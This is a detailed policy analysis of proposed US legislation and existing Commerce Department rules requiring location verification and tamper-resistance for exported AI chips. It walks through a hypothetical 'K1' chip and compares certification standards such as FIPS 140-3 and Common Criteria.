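- **20 December 2027 (one year).** Commerce issues the final rule, and exported chips must have a mechanism.
- **20 December 2028 (two years).** Commerce completes its first assessment of possible enhancements. It repeats the assessment every year for three more years.

Commerce would have to start the first study on the day of enactment. It would consult chip companies, universities, federally funded research centres and specialists in fields such as hardware security and privacy. It would then recommend mechanisms that detect smuggling effectively, cost a reasonable amount and preserve American technological leadership. These aims may conflict, and the text does not rank them.

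The schedule is tight. If Commerce used all the time allowed for each step, it would have 95 days after publishing the proposed rule to collect comments, read them and finish the final rule. When BIS asked for ideas on technical features in October 2023, it gave the public about three months just to respond. CBO expected the bureau to need ten more employees under the committee's version.

Commerce would also have to rely on techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment, which protects companies from having to install something that doesn't exist yet. But on a plain reading, if a laboratory demonstrated a much better tamper-evident housing in spring 2027, Commerce could not base the December 2027 rule on it and would have to wait for the later assessments.

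Those assessments also cover tampering in the most detail. Commerce would examine how easily someone could disable or manipulate each method, whether the method might introduce new weaknesses into the chip, and what it would cost to defeat the method on a large scale. The cost analysis would show whether an attacker's costs grow with the number of chips, as Burga wanted.

However, the answers would come a year after the first rule. The initial report has to recommend mechanisms that work, but the text does not require it to estimate the cost of an attack. The May 2025 bills followed the same order, with location verification due at 180 days and the study of tampering at one year. The sponsors evidently prefer an early, imperfect check to a long wait for a strong one. That is defensible while BIS knows so little about where exported chips are, but it means Commerce would choose the first mechanisms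 before anyone had to measure how well they resist a hostile owner.

Under the June 2026 text, Commerce would not have to act on the later assessments' findings. The Secretary "may", within two years of the assessment, require improvements that prove appropriate. The 2025 texts used "shall" instead of "may".

### Four kinds of mechanism

The June text defines a chip security mechanism as a protection in software, firmware or hardware, or a physical one, and gives four kinds:

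- periodic audits or inventories at the place where the chips are supposed to be;
- periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for, from a company with headquarters in the United States, one of its subsidiaries, or another organisation that the Secretary considers reliable;
- ping-based location verification, using a trusted server and secure software or firmware;
- any other mechanism, or combination, that the Secretary finds can show "with significant confidence" that a chip has not gone illegally to a destination of concern.

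Commerce could accept all four everywhere, but the text also lets it vary the requirement by region and by company. For example, it might accept attestations for data centres in Japan but insist on pings in Malaysia.

If an American cloud company owned the Malaysian data centre due to receive the 5,000 K1s, its subsidiary could attest every few months that it still had all of them. The Secretary would first have to determine that the company "verifiably certifies" its continuous and secure control over the chips, including their repair and disposal. The 2025 drafts called the periodic statements "certifications", but "attestations" is more accurate because the company is vouching for itself. Nobody would need to open a K1 or try to extract its private key.

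A Malaysian operator could attest only if the Secretary found it reliable, and the text gives no criteria for that finding. The continuous-control condition refers only to American companies and their subsidiaries, so it is unclear what a foreign organisation would have to prove. This looks like a drafting slip, since the drafters added reliable foreign organisations to the list but did not change the condition.

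Audits would be the other option that doesn't require changing the chip. Huizenga's amendment specifies where an audit must happen but not who must conduct it. It also lacks the accreditation and penalties that IAPS proposed for auditors. Commerce could add both in its rule. If it didn't, the words "audits or inventories" might let an owner count its own chips.

The ping-based option depends on signed replies, so the strength of the chip's own security would matter. For this option, the text requires a "trusted" server and "secure" software or firmware, but doesn't define either word. Commerce would have to specify in its rule which attacks the K1's firmware must withstand.

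The June 2026 text replaces the location verification required by the 2025 texts with a requirement that is easier to meet. A mechanism must reliably show whether a chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern, meaning a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country the Secretary adds. If the operator sent 1,000 of its K1s to an unauthorised buyer in Thailand, a mechanism that showed only that the chips were outside China would still meet the requirement.

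That is a sensible relaxation for location checks, because showing that a chip is outside China is much easier than identifying the building it is in. A check that could be wrong by several hundred kilometres might be adequate for a data centre in Malaysia, but it would be of little use in northern Vietnam, near the Chinese border. The requirement covers only diversion and not remote use, although Commerce's first study would cover chips that someone has "illegally diverted or accessed".

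### Who would have to comply?

The requirement would cover controlled AI chips and the computers that contain them if they are designed or marketed for data centres. It would apply to exports to any foreign country, including close allies, and to transfers within those countries. It would not apply to chips in the United States.

The text is less clear about which company has to act. Any of the companies that handle a K1 on its way to Malaysia could in principle arrange the audits or run the location checks. Huizenga's amendment has Commerce seek public comment on which "categories of persons" the rule should bind. It excludes companies that only manufacture chips to other companies' designs, so TSMC, which makes Nvidia's processors, would have no duty to add anything to them.

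The duty to provide information is wider than in the first bills. The May 2025 text would have let Commerce demand details for its record of exported chips only from companies with a licence or similar authorisation. The text as of June 2026 would let it demand them from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, distributing or physically guarding the chips. CBO counted a similar duty in the committee's version as a new private-sector mandate, but expected the cost to be small because companies would already have the information.

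The 2025 text would have required exporters to report credible information that something was wrong. The June text would let Commerce require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of a destination of concern, after a reasonable time for repairs. A chip that stops responding could therefore trigger a report even if nobody had evidence of smuggling. This suits the problem better, since smugglers are unlikely to leave credible evidence. But Commerce could leave this requirement out of its rule, whereas the 2025 duty was compulsory.

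### What Commerce would not have to demand

Chip companies had reason to worry that a kill switch could lose them customers and give attackers a target. The June text addresses this with a rule of construction, a clause on how to read the rest of the law. Under this clause, nothing in the section directs the Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The clause would also cover an operating licence.

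The clause only prevents someone from reading the section as an instruction to require these features. It does not forbid them, and another part preserves the Secretary's other enforcement powers under export-control law. BIS could try to use those powers to make a kill switch a condition of a particular licence. A company that wants firm protection would need a clause that bars the Secretary from requiring such features.

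The limit on hardware mandates has narrowed. The July 2025 draft said it did not direct Commerce to mandate a "hardware-based" location mechanism. That phrase could have covered most ping-based checks, because the private key that signs the replies is stored in the chip. The June 2026 text refers instead to location features that require physical changes to hardware. So Commerce could require pings from chips that already have a suitable key, and companies would only need to update software or firmware.

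It is harder to say how this applies to the K1's tamper-evident housing, which is a physical change but doesn't verify location. The maker's lawyers could argue that the housing is part of the location mechanism, since the replies can't be trusted without it, while Commerce could argue that it is a separate protection. The first rule would probably avoid the issue by requiring neither a new housing nor anything else that takes years to design. Any certificate for chips under that rule would then cover existing hardware with new firmware, which is much less than CNAS or Burga had in mind.

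The amendment would also let the Secretary waive the requirements altogether if the mechanisms unduly burden American competitiveness and are inconsistent with national security interests, and if Commerce's other powers have failed to address foreign chips that escape the rule. Commerce would have to send Congress a detailed quantitative analysis at least 30 days before granting the waiver. The August 2025 draft required only seven days' notice.

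### Who would judge whether a mechanism works?

Huizenga's amendment would leave almost every judgement to the Commerce Secretary, who would write the requirement, decide which foreign organisations are reliable and determine whether an unlisted mechanism inspires enough confidence. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy would advise, and BIS would continue to decide licence applications.

Nobody would be responsible for testing a particular product. The later assessments would examine general methods, such as ping-based verification. They might show that a certain kind of key storage is easy to defeat, but they would not establish whether the K1's has that weakness. The text also sets no pass mark for an individual chip, so the maker could obey every provision without receiving a formal finding that its product works.

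The Secretary could still give NIST the technical work, since NIST is part of the Commerce Department. The amendment includes tasks that would suit it, such as updating the "vulnerability and threat models", which describe who might attack a chip and how, and developing common definitions for tracing products from manufacture to disposal. NIST could also take part as one of the federal agencies that Commerce must consult for their expertise. But the Secretary would decide whether to involve NIST, and a later Secretary could end the arrangement.

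The omission may have more to do with committee jurisdiction than with any view of NIST's abilities. The House Foreign Affairs Committee, which approved the Act, has authority over export controls, while the Science Committee oversees NIST. Giving NIST a large role would have given the Science Committee grounds to claim jurisdiction over the bill too.

One argument for leaving so much to the Secretary is that Commerce could start with audits, learn which chips go missing, and tighten the rule as the technology improves, without returning to Congress each time. A law that named a standard and a certifier in 2026 might commit the government to a test that attackers soon learned to get around.

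A weak rule would be hard to challenge. The amendment applies two provisions of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to its own requirements. One keeps much of what companies submit confidential, and the other exempts export-control decisions from most of the usual rules on public procedure and court review. If Commerce accepted a firmware check that a competent laboratory could break in a week, outsiders might never see the evidence it relied on. Congress would receive reports, possibly with classified annexes, but they would come from Commerce itself.

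A company would also gain little by exceeding the minimum. CNAS and Burga proposed rewarding better chips with easier exports. The June text would only require Commerce to tell Congress whether it recommends more flexible controls for chips with security mechanisms, and to develop unspecified "incentives" for adopting them. The 2025 drafts gave faster licence processing as an example of an incentive, but the sponsors have since removed it.

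### A separate bill for NIST

A June 2026 substitute text of the AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, would have NIST's AI centre help develop voluntary standards on "hardware security mechanisms", among other tasks. The centre would receive $20 million a year and could hire up to 15 experts under special rules. Its mandate would end after five years.

The centre would have no regulatory power, but the two bills would complement each other fairly well if Congress passed both. The centre could set standards for how a chip should protect its key and what a tester should try, and BIS could cite those standards instead of writing its own. However, Huizenga's amendment does not mention the centre and would not require BIS to wait for its standards or use them.

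The two bills' schedules are also poorly matched. BIS would have to issue its final rule within a year, which leaves very little time for a new standard. The centre's work would be more useful for the later assessments, the last of which would fall five years after enactment. If both bills became law on the same day and the centre's five years ran from then, its mandate would expire just as Commerce finished the last assessment.

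"Hardware security mechanisms" is also a broad phrase. It could cover a feature that proves to BIS where a chip is, or protections that stop thieves from copying an AI model out of a data centre. Chip companies and their customers both want the second kind, so voluntary work may well shift towards it.

### Where the defence bill stands

The Chip Security Act's best chance of passing this year is as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, which authorises Pentagon programmes. Congress has passed a version of that bill every year for more than half a century, so sponsors of other measures like to attach theirs to it.

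According to a press report of 15 July 2026, republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks as *Tech* (2026), an amendment from the managers of the Senate's defence bill would add the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment, and Banks's own AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict chip sales to China. Beijing objected within days, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

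The House passed its defence bill on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). The Senate moved more slowly, so Cooper and Burke's mid-October comparison, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), had to use a Senate Armed Services Committee version alongside the bill the House had passed.

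The main obstacle in the Senate was the Banking Committee, which oversees export controls and had held Cotton's bill since May 2025. On 3 December its chairman, Tim Scott, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) described Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to add three export-control bills, and Bloomberg expected them to release the whole package within days.

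The Chip Security Act is probably one of the three. When Banks urged the Senate to pass the package, he said it included legislation from Cotton (IANS, *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now*, 2026). But a chip measure can be dropped from a defence bill at a late stage, as the GAIN AI Act was in 2025.

The deadline and the requirements also depend on which text the negotiators use. If they return to Cotton's original and the President signs it in December, Commerce will have until June 2027 to require location verification on every controlled chip sent abroad. Under Huizenga's amendment, it would have until December 2027, and for some buyers it could accept a periodic letter from the chips' owner instead.

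## What testing does the Commerce Department already require for exported chips?

One Commerce Department rule already requires independent laboratories to test certain AI chips before they are exported to China or Macau. It took effect on 15 January 2026. The laboratories confirm how powerful the chips are but don't have to try to break any security feature. A year earlier, Commerce came closer to location verification in a set of rules called the AI diffusion framework, which it stopped enforcing within four months.

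### What an exporter has to certify

The January 2026 rule applies to chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, provided they were already on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. A guide from the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher, *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China While Privileging* (2026), describes the rule as fairly narrowly tailored to those two chips. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that only shipments from the United States qualify for case-by-case review. A chip sent to China from a warehouse in Singapore still faces a presumption of denial.

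Suppose the K1 qualifies and its maker wants to sell 5,000 to a cloud company in Shanghai. The application would need nine items, which BIS calls certifications. They cover the following matters:

- **American supply.** The maker reports how many K1s it has shipped to US customers and certifies that the sale will not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that serves them. Because of the 50% cap on sales to China and Macau, it must already have shipped at least 10,000 K1s at home.
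- **Performance.** It states the chip's processing performance, memory bandwidth, memory capacity, connection speed and peak power use, and explains any changes since launch.
- **Users.** It confirms that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use. It describes how the buyer screens customers, and lists any remote users from China and seven other places.
- **The buyer's conduct.** It describes the physical security at the buyer's site. If the buyer rents out computing power, the maker also verifies that AI models trained on the chips won't go to undisclosed users without permission.
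- **Testing.** It confirms that a qualified outside laboratory will review every shipment, and names the laboratory.

The maker knows its own sales figures, but it depends on the Shanghai company for most of what it says about users and security. The rule lets it verify the conditions on rented computing "through the ultimate consignee, if necessary", so it may rely on the buyer's own word that the buyer will comply. BIS says it will routinely confirm the relevant items by whatever methods it considers appropriate, but it doesn't name any. False statements can bring penalties, but these are a greater threat to an American chip company than to a buyer in Shanghai.

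The laboratory's certificate is the only one of these assurances that must come from an independent body.

### Who may test, and who sees the result

The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and not be controlled by companies from China or other arms-embargoed places. It may not own a stake in any party to the deal or gain anything from the export beyond its fee. It must also have the expertise to check the exporter's technical claims.

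BIS does not require accreditation, however, and the rule sets up no procedure for approving laboratories in advance. The exporter picks the laboratory, and BIS can disqualify it "at any time and for any reason", after which the exporter loses access to case-by-case review until it finds another. Under a separate rule on chip factories, BIS does keep lists of approved chip designers and packaging companies that companies can apply to join, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026). BIS could set up a similar list and application process for laboratories.

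The requirement to test chips in the United States may also be a way to collect import duty on them. Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, so the requirement means they must enter the United States before going to China. Covington explains that the government introduced a 25% import duty on similar chips at about the same time.

The laboratory must review every shipment, but BIS's introduction to the rule allows it to choose a representative sample to test. The rule sets no sample size. If 50 of the 5,000 K1s were faster than the maker had declared, a random sample of 50 would have about a 40% chance of including one of them. The laboratory would need to test about 290 chips to raise that chance to 95%. Missing a few fast chips probably matters little for performance testing, since chips of the same model are much alike and a manufacturer would gain little by hiding a few fast ones.

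The test can also come after BIS has made its licensing decision, because an application may include either the laboratory's certificate or a promise to submit it before export. The K1's maker could therefore get its licence, then have the chips tested and file the certificate shortly before shipping. BIS would have granted the licence without considering the certificate, but the maker could not use the licence until it filed the certificate.

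The laboratory gives its certificate to the exporter, who files it with BIS. The rule doesn't require the exporter to include the underlying measurements or the laboratory to tell BIS about a failed test. An exporter who disliked the first laboratory's findings could hire a second, although it would be illegal to ship chips it knew it had misdescribed.

### Measuring a chip is easier than attacking it

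The rule lists four figures that the laboratory must be able to confirm: processing performance, memory bandwidth, connection speed and the capacity of the memory packaged with the chip. Each must be at or below what the exporter declared. The exporter must also declare peak power use, but the list omits it.

BIS said in its January press release that the testing would verify a product's "performance and security", but the rule contains no security test. The rule's summary mentions only "performance specifications", and its security conditions concern the buyer's premises and customers.

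The testing requirement might also cover security features, because the laboratory has to confirm the "technical capabilities and functions" described in the application, and the four figures are not an exhaustive list. If the K1's maker wrote that the chip answers location checks, the laboratory might have to confirm this too. But it could do so by sending a few requests and seeing whether the chip replied. It would not have to test whether the buyer could copy the private key and make another device give the same replies.

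Testing a chip's memory bandwidth is very different from testing its resistance to attack. A laboratory checks bandwidth by running the chip and comparing the result with the declared figure. Two competent laboratories should get nearly the same number, so a careful test largely settles whether the chip is within the limit. An attack test doesn't produce a comparable number. If a team spends three weeks trying to extract the K1's key and fails, the key may be safe, or the team may have needed more time, better equipment or a different method. The result depends on the testers' skill and budget, and it can become outdated when someone publishes a new method of attack.

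Even a performance limit can raise a security question. Suppose the K1 was originally too fast for the rule and its maker slowed it down with firmware. A laboratory could truthfully certify the slower speed, but the certificate would no longer be accurate if the buyer loaded different firmware after export and restored the original speed. The rule does not explicitly require the laboratory to check whether a buyer could do this.

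### The diffusion framework's location clause

BIS had asked about location a year earlier. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which set worldwide limits on exports of AI chips. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, the framework sorted countries into three tiers. Most fell into the middle tier, which allowed each country the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100s.

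A company in one of these countries, such as a large data-centre operator in Malaysia, could get more chips by becoming a "national validated end user", a buyer that BIS had vetted to run data centres in one named country. Its allowance did not count towards the country's total. It started at the equivalent of about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 and would have risen to about 320,000 in 2027.

BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* required applicants to submit, among other things, an overview of their ability to verify that controlled chips had not left the approved country. BIS suggested, as an example, using "the ping times to nearby secure servers".

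Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* cites this precedent. It mattered because BIS could have turned down an applicant with no credible answer, but applicants had to provide very little. An "overview" of an ability could be a few paragraphs, and BIS did not specify how accurate the checks had to be or how often the company should run them. Nobody independent had to test them, even though the applicant was also the company holding the chips.

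The framework's continuing obligations did not include location checks either. The closest requirement was a report every six months on how many chips the company had and where they were. Earlier rules for the programme, in BIS's *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*, treated whatever an applicant submitted as a continuing statement of fact and required the applicant to report significant changes promptly. So a company that claimed it could ping its chips would have had to tell BIS if it lost that ability. The same rules required companies to accept on-site reviews by US officials, which would have been a better test of an operator's honesty.

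The framework's security guidelines came closer to certification. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, data centres had to meet a long list of security controls written by NIST. An outside assessor had to attest to this every year and make the attestation available to BIS. The assessor needed accreditation from FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, and experience certifying a cloud provider at FedRAMP's "high" level. This arrangement divided the work more clearly than any of the think tanks' proposals do. NIST would have written the standard, FedRAMP would have accredited the assessors, the assessors would have examined the data centre, and BIS would have decided who could receive chips.

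However, the assessors would have examined data centres rather than chips. The guidelines called for "software and hardware mechanisms to detect and defeat tampering", but did not specify the kind of attacker or how much tampering the mechanisms had to withstand. The yearly attestation also covered only "the above" NIST controls, and the tampering requirement came further down the list, so on a strict reading no assessor had to check it.

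### What became of it

Commerce announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. The department called the framework's policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive", according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit agency. Commerce was criticizing the framework as a whole, so the announcement is not evidence that BIS had found a fault in location checks.

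The text stayed in the regulations for another year and a half. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported that BIS sent a replacement rule to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it in March. GAO concluded in May that the framework was still legally in effect, despite Commerce's policy of ignoring it. The location item was still in the published regulations that June.

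BIS finally rescinded most of the framework in its November 2026 rule. Morrison Foerster names two parts that BIS kept: a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of a control on foreign-made products. The location item is not one of them, so BIS almost certainly rescinded it too.

### Building a security certificate from these parts

A certification scheme for the K1's security features could borrow much from the January 2026 rule. The rule's conditions on a laboratory's ownership and its requirement to file a certificate before export would carry over almost unchanged. BIS could also take the idea of using assessors that another body has accredited from the diffusion framework. FedRAMP accreditation would not be enough, because an assessor who can audit a cloud provider well may not know how to open a chip's housing.

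The January rule's practice of testing every shipment would need to change, because attacking a chip properly may take months and destroy the samples. A laboratory could instead attack the K1's design once, in depth, and certify a particular version of the hardware and firmware. Before each export, a second, much cheaper test would confirm that a sample of the chips matched that version. The January rule already provides most of what this second test needs.

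The first test would also need a written requirement that defines the attacker. BIS's current rule doesn't need one because the exporter declares a number and the laboratory checks it. If exporters could also declare their own level of security, they would have a strong incentive to choose one that was easy to meet.

If the certificate is meant to qualify a chip for easier export treatment, BIS should receive it before deciding on the licence, along with a report of what the testers tried and where they succeeded. Laboratories should also send failed results directly to BIS, so that a chipmaker can't go from one laboratory to the next until one misses the flaw.

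The January rule also gives BIS no procedure for handling a certificate that is no longer accurate. BIS can disqualify a laboratory, which is a sensible response to careless work, but even an excellent laboratory may certify the K1 a year before someone discovers how to copy its key. BIS would then need a way to withdraw the certificate and decide what to do about the 5,000 chips already abroad. It could require a firmware update if that would fix the flaw. If the flaw were in the silicon, BIS might have to send inspectors to count the chips.

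## Which existing standards could be used, and what would they leave uncovered?

BIS could base a requirement for the K1's security features on existing standards for storing cryptographic keys, evaluating hardware's resistance to attack, protecting firmware and exchanging signed measurements. However, these standards were not written to establish which country a chip is in, and they mostly assume that the owner wants the product to be secure.

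Few of the proposals specify a standard. CNAS named FIPS 140-3 and two Open Compute Project schemes, S.A.F.E. and Caliptra, but not which of the four FIPS levels an exported chip should reach. BIS's 2023 request and Huizenga's June 2026 amendment call for properties such as "tamperproof" key storage or "secure" firmware but leave the choice of standard to others. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) sets out 25 design goals for chips that could prove how their owners use them. The goals include accurate timekeeping and resistance to invasive attacks, but no certification standard.

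### FIPS 140-3 and the secret key

FIPS 140-3 applies to cryptographic modules, which are the hardware, software and firmware that perform cryptographic operations inside a defined boundary. Federal agencies must use validated modules when they protect sensitive information with cryptography, so many companies seek validation in order to sell to them.

The K1's maker might draw the boundary around the small security processor that holds the chip's private key. It would then hire an accredited private laboratory to test that processor and send a report to the Cryptographic Module Validation Program, which NIST runs with the Canadian government. If the programme accepted the report, it would issue a certificate.

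NIST already does most of the jobs that the AI chip proposals leave unassigned. It publishes the standard, accredits the laboratories and, with Canada, signs the certificates. It also has long experience of certifying hardware, although the programme has a queue. It is therefore a little surprising that the think tanks did not propose NIST as the certifier for governance features.

The laboratory rates a module separately in areas such as key management, firmware and physical security. The overall level is the lowest rating in any area that has one. On physical tampering, the four levels require the following:

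- **Level 1:** ordinary production-grade components. The module doesn't have to reveal or resist tampering.
- **Level 2:** evidence of tampering. The module needs an opaque coating, enclosure or seal that shows damage if someone tries to get inside.
- **Level 3:** a hard coating or strong enclosure that an attacker would probably wreck the module by penetrating. If the module has a removable cover, opening it must erase the keys. The module must also stay secure at abnormal temperatures and voltages.
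- **Level 4:** an envelope that detects penetration and immediately erases unprotected keys. A single chip can instead have a coating that nobody can peel off or dissolve without a high risk of serious damage to the chip. The module also needs protection against deliberately induced faults.

Level 2 roughly corresponds to a tamper-evident housing. A certificate at that level would provide more assurance about a Malaysian data centre that admits auditors, who could check the seals, than about one that doesn't.

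Even Level 4 is a poor fit for export enforcement, because the standard protects keys and a smuggler wants computing power. If a thief opens a bank's encryption device and it erases its keys, the thief gets nothing of value. But if a K1 erased its key and kept computing, a smuggler would still have a working AI chip, and BIS would learn only that the chip had stopped answering location checks.

Petrie and Aarne think tamper-evidence is enough to verify what a chip has already done, provided nobody could tamper with large numbers of chips unnoticed. For promises about future use, they want an enclosure that permanently disables the accelerator before an attacker can extract the keys or get round the controls. FIPS 140-3 doesn't require such an enclosure at any level.

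A company's certificate also may not cover every area of the standard. CNAS lists resistance to side-channel attacks among the subjects FIPS 140-3 covers. In such an attack, someone might measure a chip's power use while it signs messages and work out the private key from the pattern. The standard has an area for these "non-invasive" attacks, but two certificates for AMD security processors, NIST's *Certificate #5085* and *Certificate #4941*, mark it as not applicable.

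That omission would matter a great deal for the K1. Petrie and Aarne want protection against non-invasive attacks because such attacks can scale. An operator who learned to read keys from outside the housing might copy all 5,000 without damaging a seal, and an auditor would find every K1 intact. BIS would have to ask specifically for evidence on side channels, because the overall level would not guarantee it.

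### Which AI chips already have a certificate?

At least one major AI accelerator, NVIDIA's H100, has a FIPS 140-3 certificate. Corsec, NVIDIA's certification consultant, announced in *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* that the chip achieved Level 2 under certificate number 5446. The certificate probably dates from around the end of July 2026, almost four years after the chip went on sale. *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026), from the certification archive sec-certs, shows NIST still resolving comments on the H100 on 25 July. *Cryptographic Testing*, a list of certificates from the laboratory atsec, dates number 5445 to 28 July and number 5461 to 5 August, though NIST doesn't always issue numbers in strict date order.

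Corsec's announcement gives the overall level but not the module's boundary. An overall Level 2 rating requires at least Level 2 physical security, which means tamper-evidence. A single chip's ordinary opaque package may meet much of that requirement.

CNAS wrote in December 2024 that the H100's protections for customers' data could not withstand an attacker with physical access. The certificate is consistent with this, because a chip can show signs of tampering, as Level 2 requires, and still let an attacker who is willing to leave evidence extract its secrets. An export official would be seriously mistaken to take "FIPS validated" to mean that a chip is secure in a smuggler's possession.

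The announcement also covers only the H100. It doesn't mention the closely related H200, one of the chips covered by the January 2026 rule on sales to China.

NVIDIA has also sought validation for a newer product. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* tracks a module called "NVIDIA Vera PSC", which shares its name with NVIDIA's Vera data-centre processor. The module entered NIST's process in August 2026 and was still under review on 6 November. By 23 November it was not among the 174 entries displayed on NIST's *Modules In Process List*. It may have passed, or it may be one of nine other entries that NIST kept off the public list.

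Neither that list nor NIST's *IUT List*, which covers modules still at the laboratories, includes any NVIDIA graphics processor. AMD's only entry on the two lists is its Versal ACAP, a reconfigurable chip. Companies can keep products off these lists, so a newer accelerator could be in the queue without the public knowing.

Many of the other relevant certificates cover parts that work alongside an accelerator. The AMD certificates are for security processors inside two generations of its EPYC server processors, Genoa and Turin. Both are Level 1 overall, although Turin reached Level 3 for software and firmware security. Google has a certificate for its Titan-BPN module, listed among the validations NIST (2026) published in March. These certificates might help a buyer who needs to trust the whole server, but they don't cover the accelerator.

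Other products offer stronger physical protection. Utimaco's *u.trust GP HSM Se-Series Achieves FIPS 140-3 Level 3 Certification* announces a Level 3 certificate for a hardware security module, a device mainly for guarding keys. Apple has a key store for its own processors under review, and the name on NIST's list includes "SL2/PHY3", indicating Level 2 overall and Level 3 for physical security. Marvell has sent laboratories two Level 3 modules meant to be embedded in larger chips.

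These examples suggest that the K1's maker could put a small, well-protected key store on the same piece of silicon as the computing circuits and have only that part certified. It would then not have to build a Level 3 enclosure around a chip that draws hundreds of watts. However, the certificate would not show that the rest of the K1 behaved properly.

### Common Criteria and the choice of attacker

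Common Criteria is more flexible than FIPS 140-3 because it doesn't prescribe one set of security features. It is an international method for stating what a product should protect against and evaluating whether it does. Its 2022 edition, also published as ISO/IEC 15408, keeps the two documents that most evaluations depend on.

A protection profile sets requirements for a type of product, such as a smart card or a firewall. It lists the threats the product must resist and what can be assumed about its surroundings. A government, an industry group or a company can write one. A security target does the same for one specific product. In it, the K1's maker would state exactly which parts of the chip were under evaluation and what they were supposed to do. A laboratory would then evaluate the K1 against the target, and a national certification body would decide whether to issue a certificate.

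The assumptions behind a certification can matter more than the result. A widely used profile for network equipment assumes that the owner keeps the device physically secure, which is reasonable for a company protecting its own router. If the K1's security target made the same assumption, the chip could pass without anyone testing whether an operator in Malaysia, the most likely attacker, could open it.

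Smart cards offer a better precedent. A bank gives its customers cards containing secrets that the customers are not supposed to extract. The main European protection profile for smart-card chips therefore covers threats such as probing the circuits, inducing faults and measuring the signals that leak during use. An AI chip profile could borrow many of these threats, although evaluators would need new methods for a much larger and hotter device.

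Common Criteria certificates usually give an evaluation assurance level from EAL1 to EAL7. A higher level means that evaluators examined the design, documents and testing more rigorously, not necessarily that the product has stronger security features. A separate scale, from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5, describes how evaluators search for vulnerabilities and how capable an attacker the product should resist.

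The sec-certs record for a Google product, for example, lists its certificate as "EAL4+", where the plus sign stands for three additions to the standard package. One requires more detailed testing, another covers whether security is adequate at the sites where Google develops the product, and the third is AVA_VAN.5, the highest rating for vulnerability assessment. An evaluation at only "EAL4" would assume a much less capable attacker.

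Evaluators score each attack by the time, expertise, equipment, inside knowledge and access to the product that it requires. A product can pass even if they find a way to break it, as long as the attack scores above the threshold. AVA_VAN.5 therefore means resistance to attackers with "high" potential, but not necessarily to a government laboratory with years to work and many samples.

Smart-card evaluators score the work of discovering an attack separately from the work of repeating it, then add the two scores. An attack that takes a large research effort once and an afternoon for each repeat could therefore get the same total as one that takes moderate effort every time. BIS would need to see both scores to apply Burga's test of whether an attack's cost grows with the number of chips.

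No AI accelerator appears to hold a Common Criteria certificate of this kind, and no protection profile seems to exist for export-governance features. Someone would have to write one, and it would be the right place to state that the chips' owner may be hostile, has thousands of samples and can work on them in private. Common Criteria is the most promising existing framework mainly because it leaves room for such a profile, but writing the profile is the hardest part.

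### Firmware and signed measurements

A well-protected key is of little use if the owner can load firmware that misuses it. NIST's Special Publication 800-193, from 2018, gives guidelines for firmware throughout a computer, including the firmware in its components. They cover three stages:

- **Protection:** the device accepts only authorised changes, typically by checking a digital signature before it installs an update.
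- **Detection:** the device checks whether its firmware or important settings have become corrupted.
- **Recovery:** the device restores a trustworthy version if the check fails.

If the Malaysian operator tried to install firmware that reported false information, the K1 should reject it. If the operator altered the stored firmware anyway, the K1 should detect the change when it next started and restore a genuine copy.

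Many of the necessary functions already exist. NVIDIA has authenticated the firmware on its data-centre chips since the V100. It later added encrypted firmware, the ability to revoke old versions and protection against induced faults. With the H100 generation, it added an on-chip root of trust (a small component that the rest of the security depends on) and a start-up process that records measurements of the firmware.

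But SP 800-193 doesn't grade how well a chip resists someone who opens its package. Petrie and Aarne describe a common physical attack in which someone replaces the firmware and then disturbs the chip's voltage at the exact moment it checks the signature, which can make an unprotected chip accept the forgery. A chip whose ordinary design follows the guidelines could still be vulnerable to this attack. NIST also has no programme to certify compliance with SP 800-193, so a claim of compliance may come only from the manufacturer.

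The industry group DMTF publishes the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) as a common language for remote attestation between components. Version 1.4, from 2025, added cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers.

In a typical exchange, a server's main processor requests the K1's certificates, which link the chip's public key to its manufacturer. The processor then sends a random number, and the K1 signs a reply containing that number and its firmware measurements. The number is new each time, so a recording of an earlier reply won't work.

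SPDM does not establish that the measurements are good, so the checker must compare them with reference values, usually from the manufacturer. A correct exchange also would not expose a copied key, since the device holding the copy could follow SPDM perfectly.

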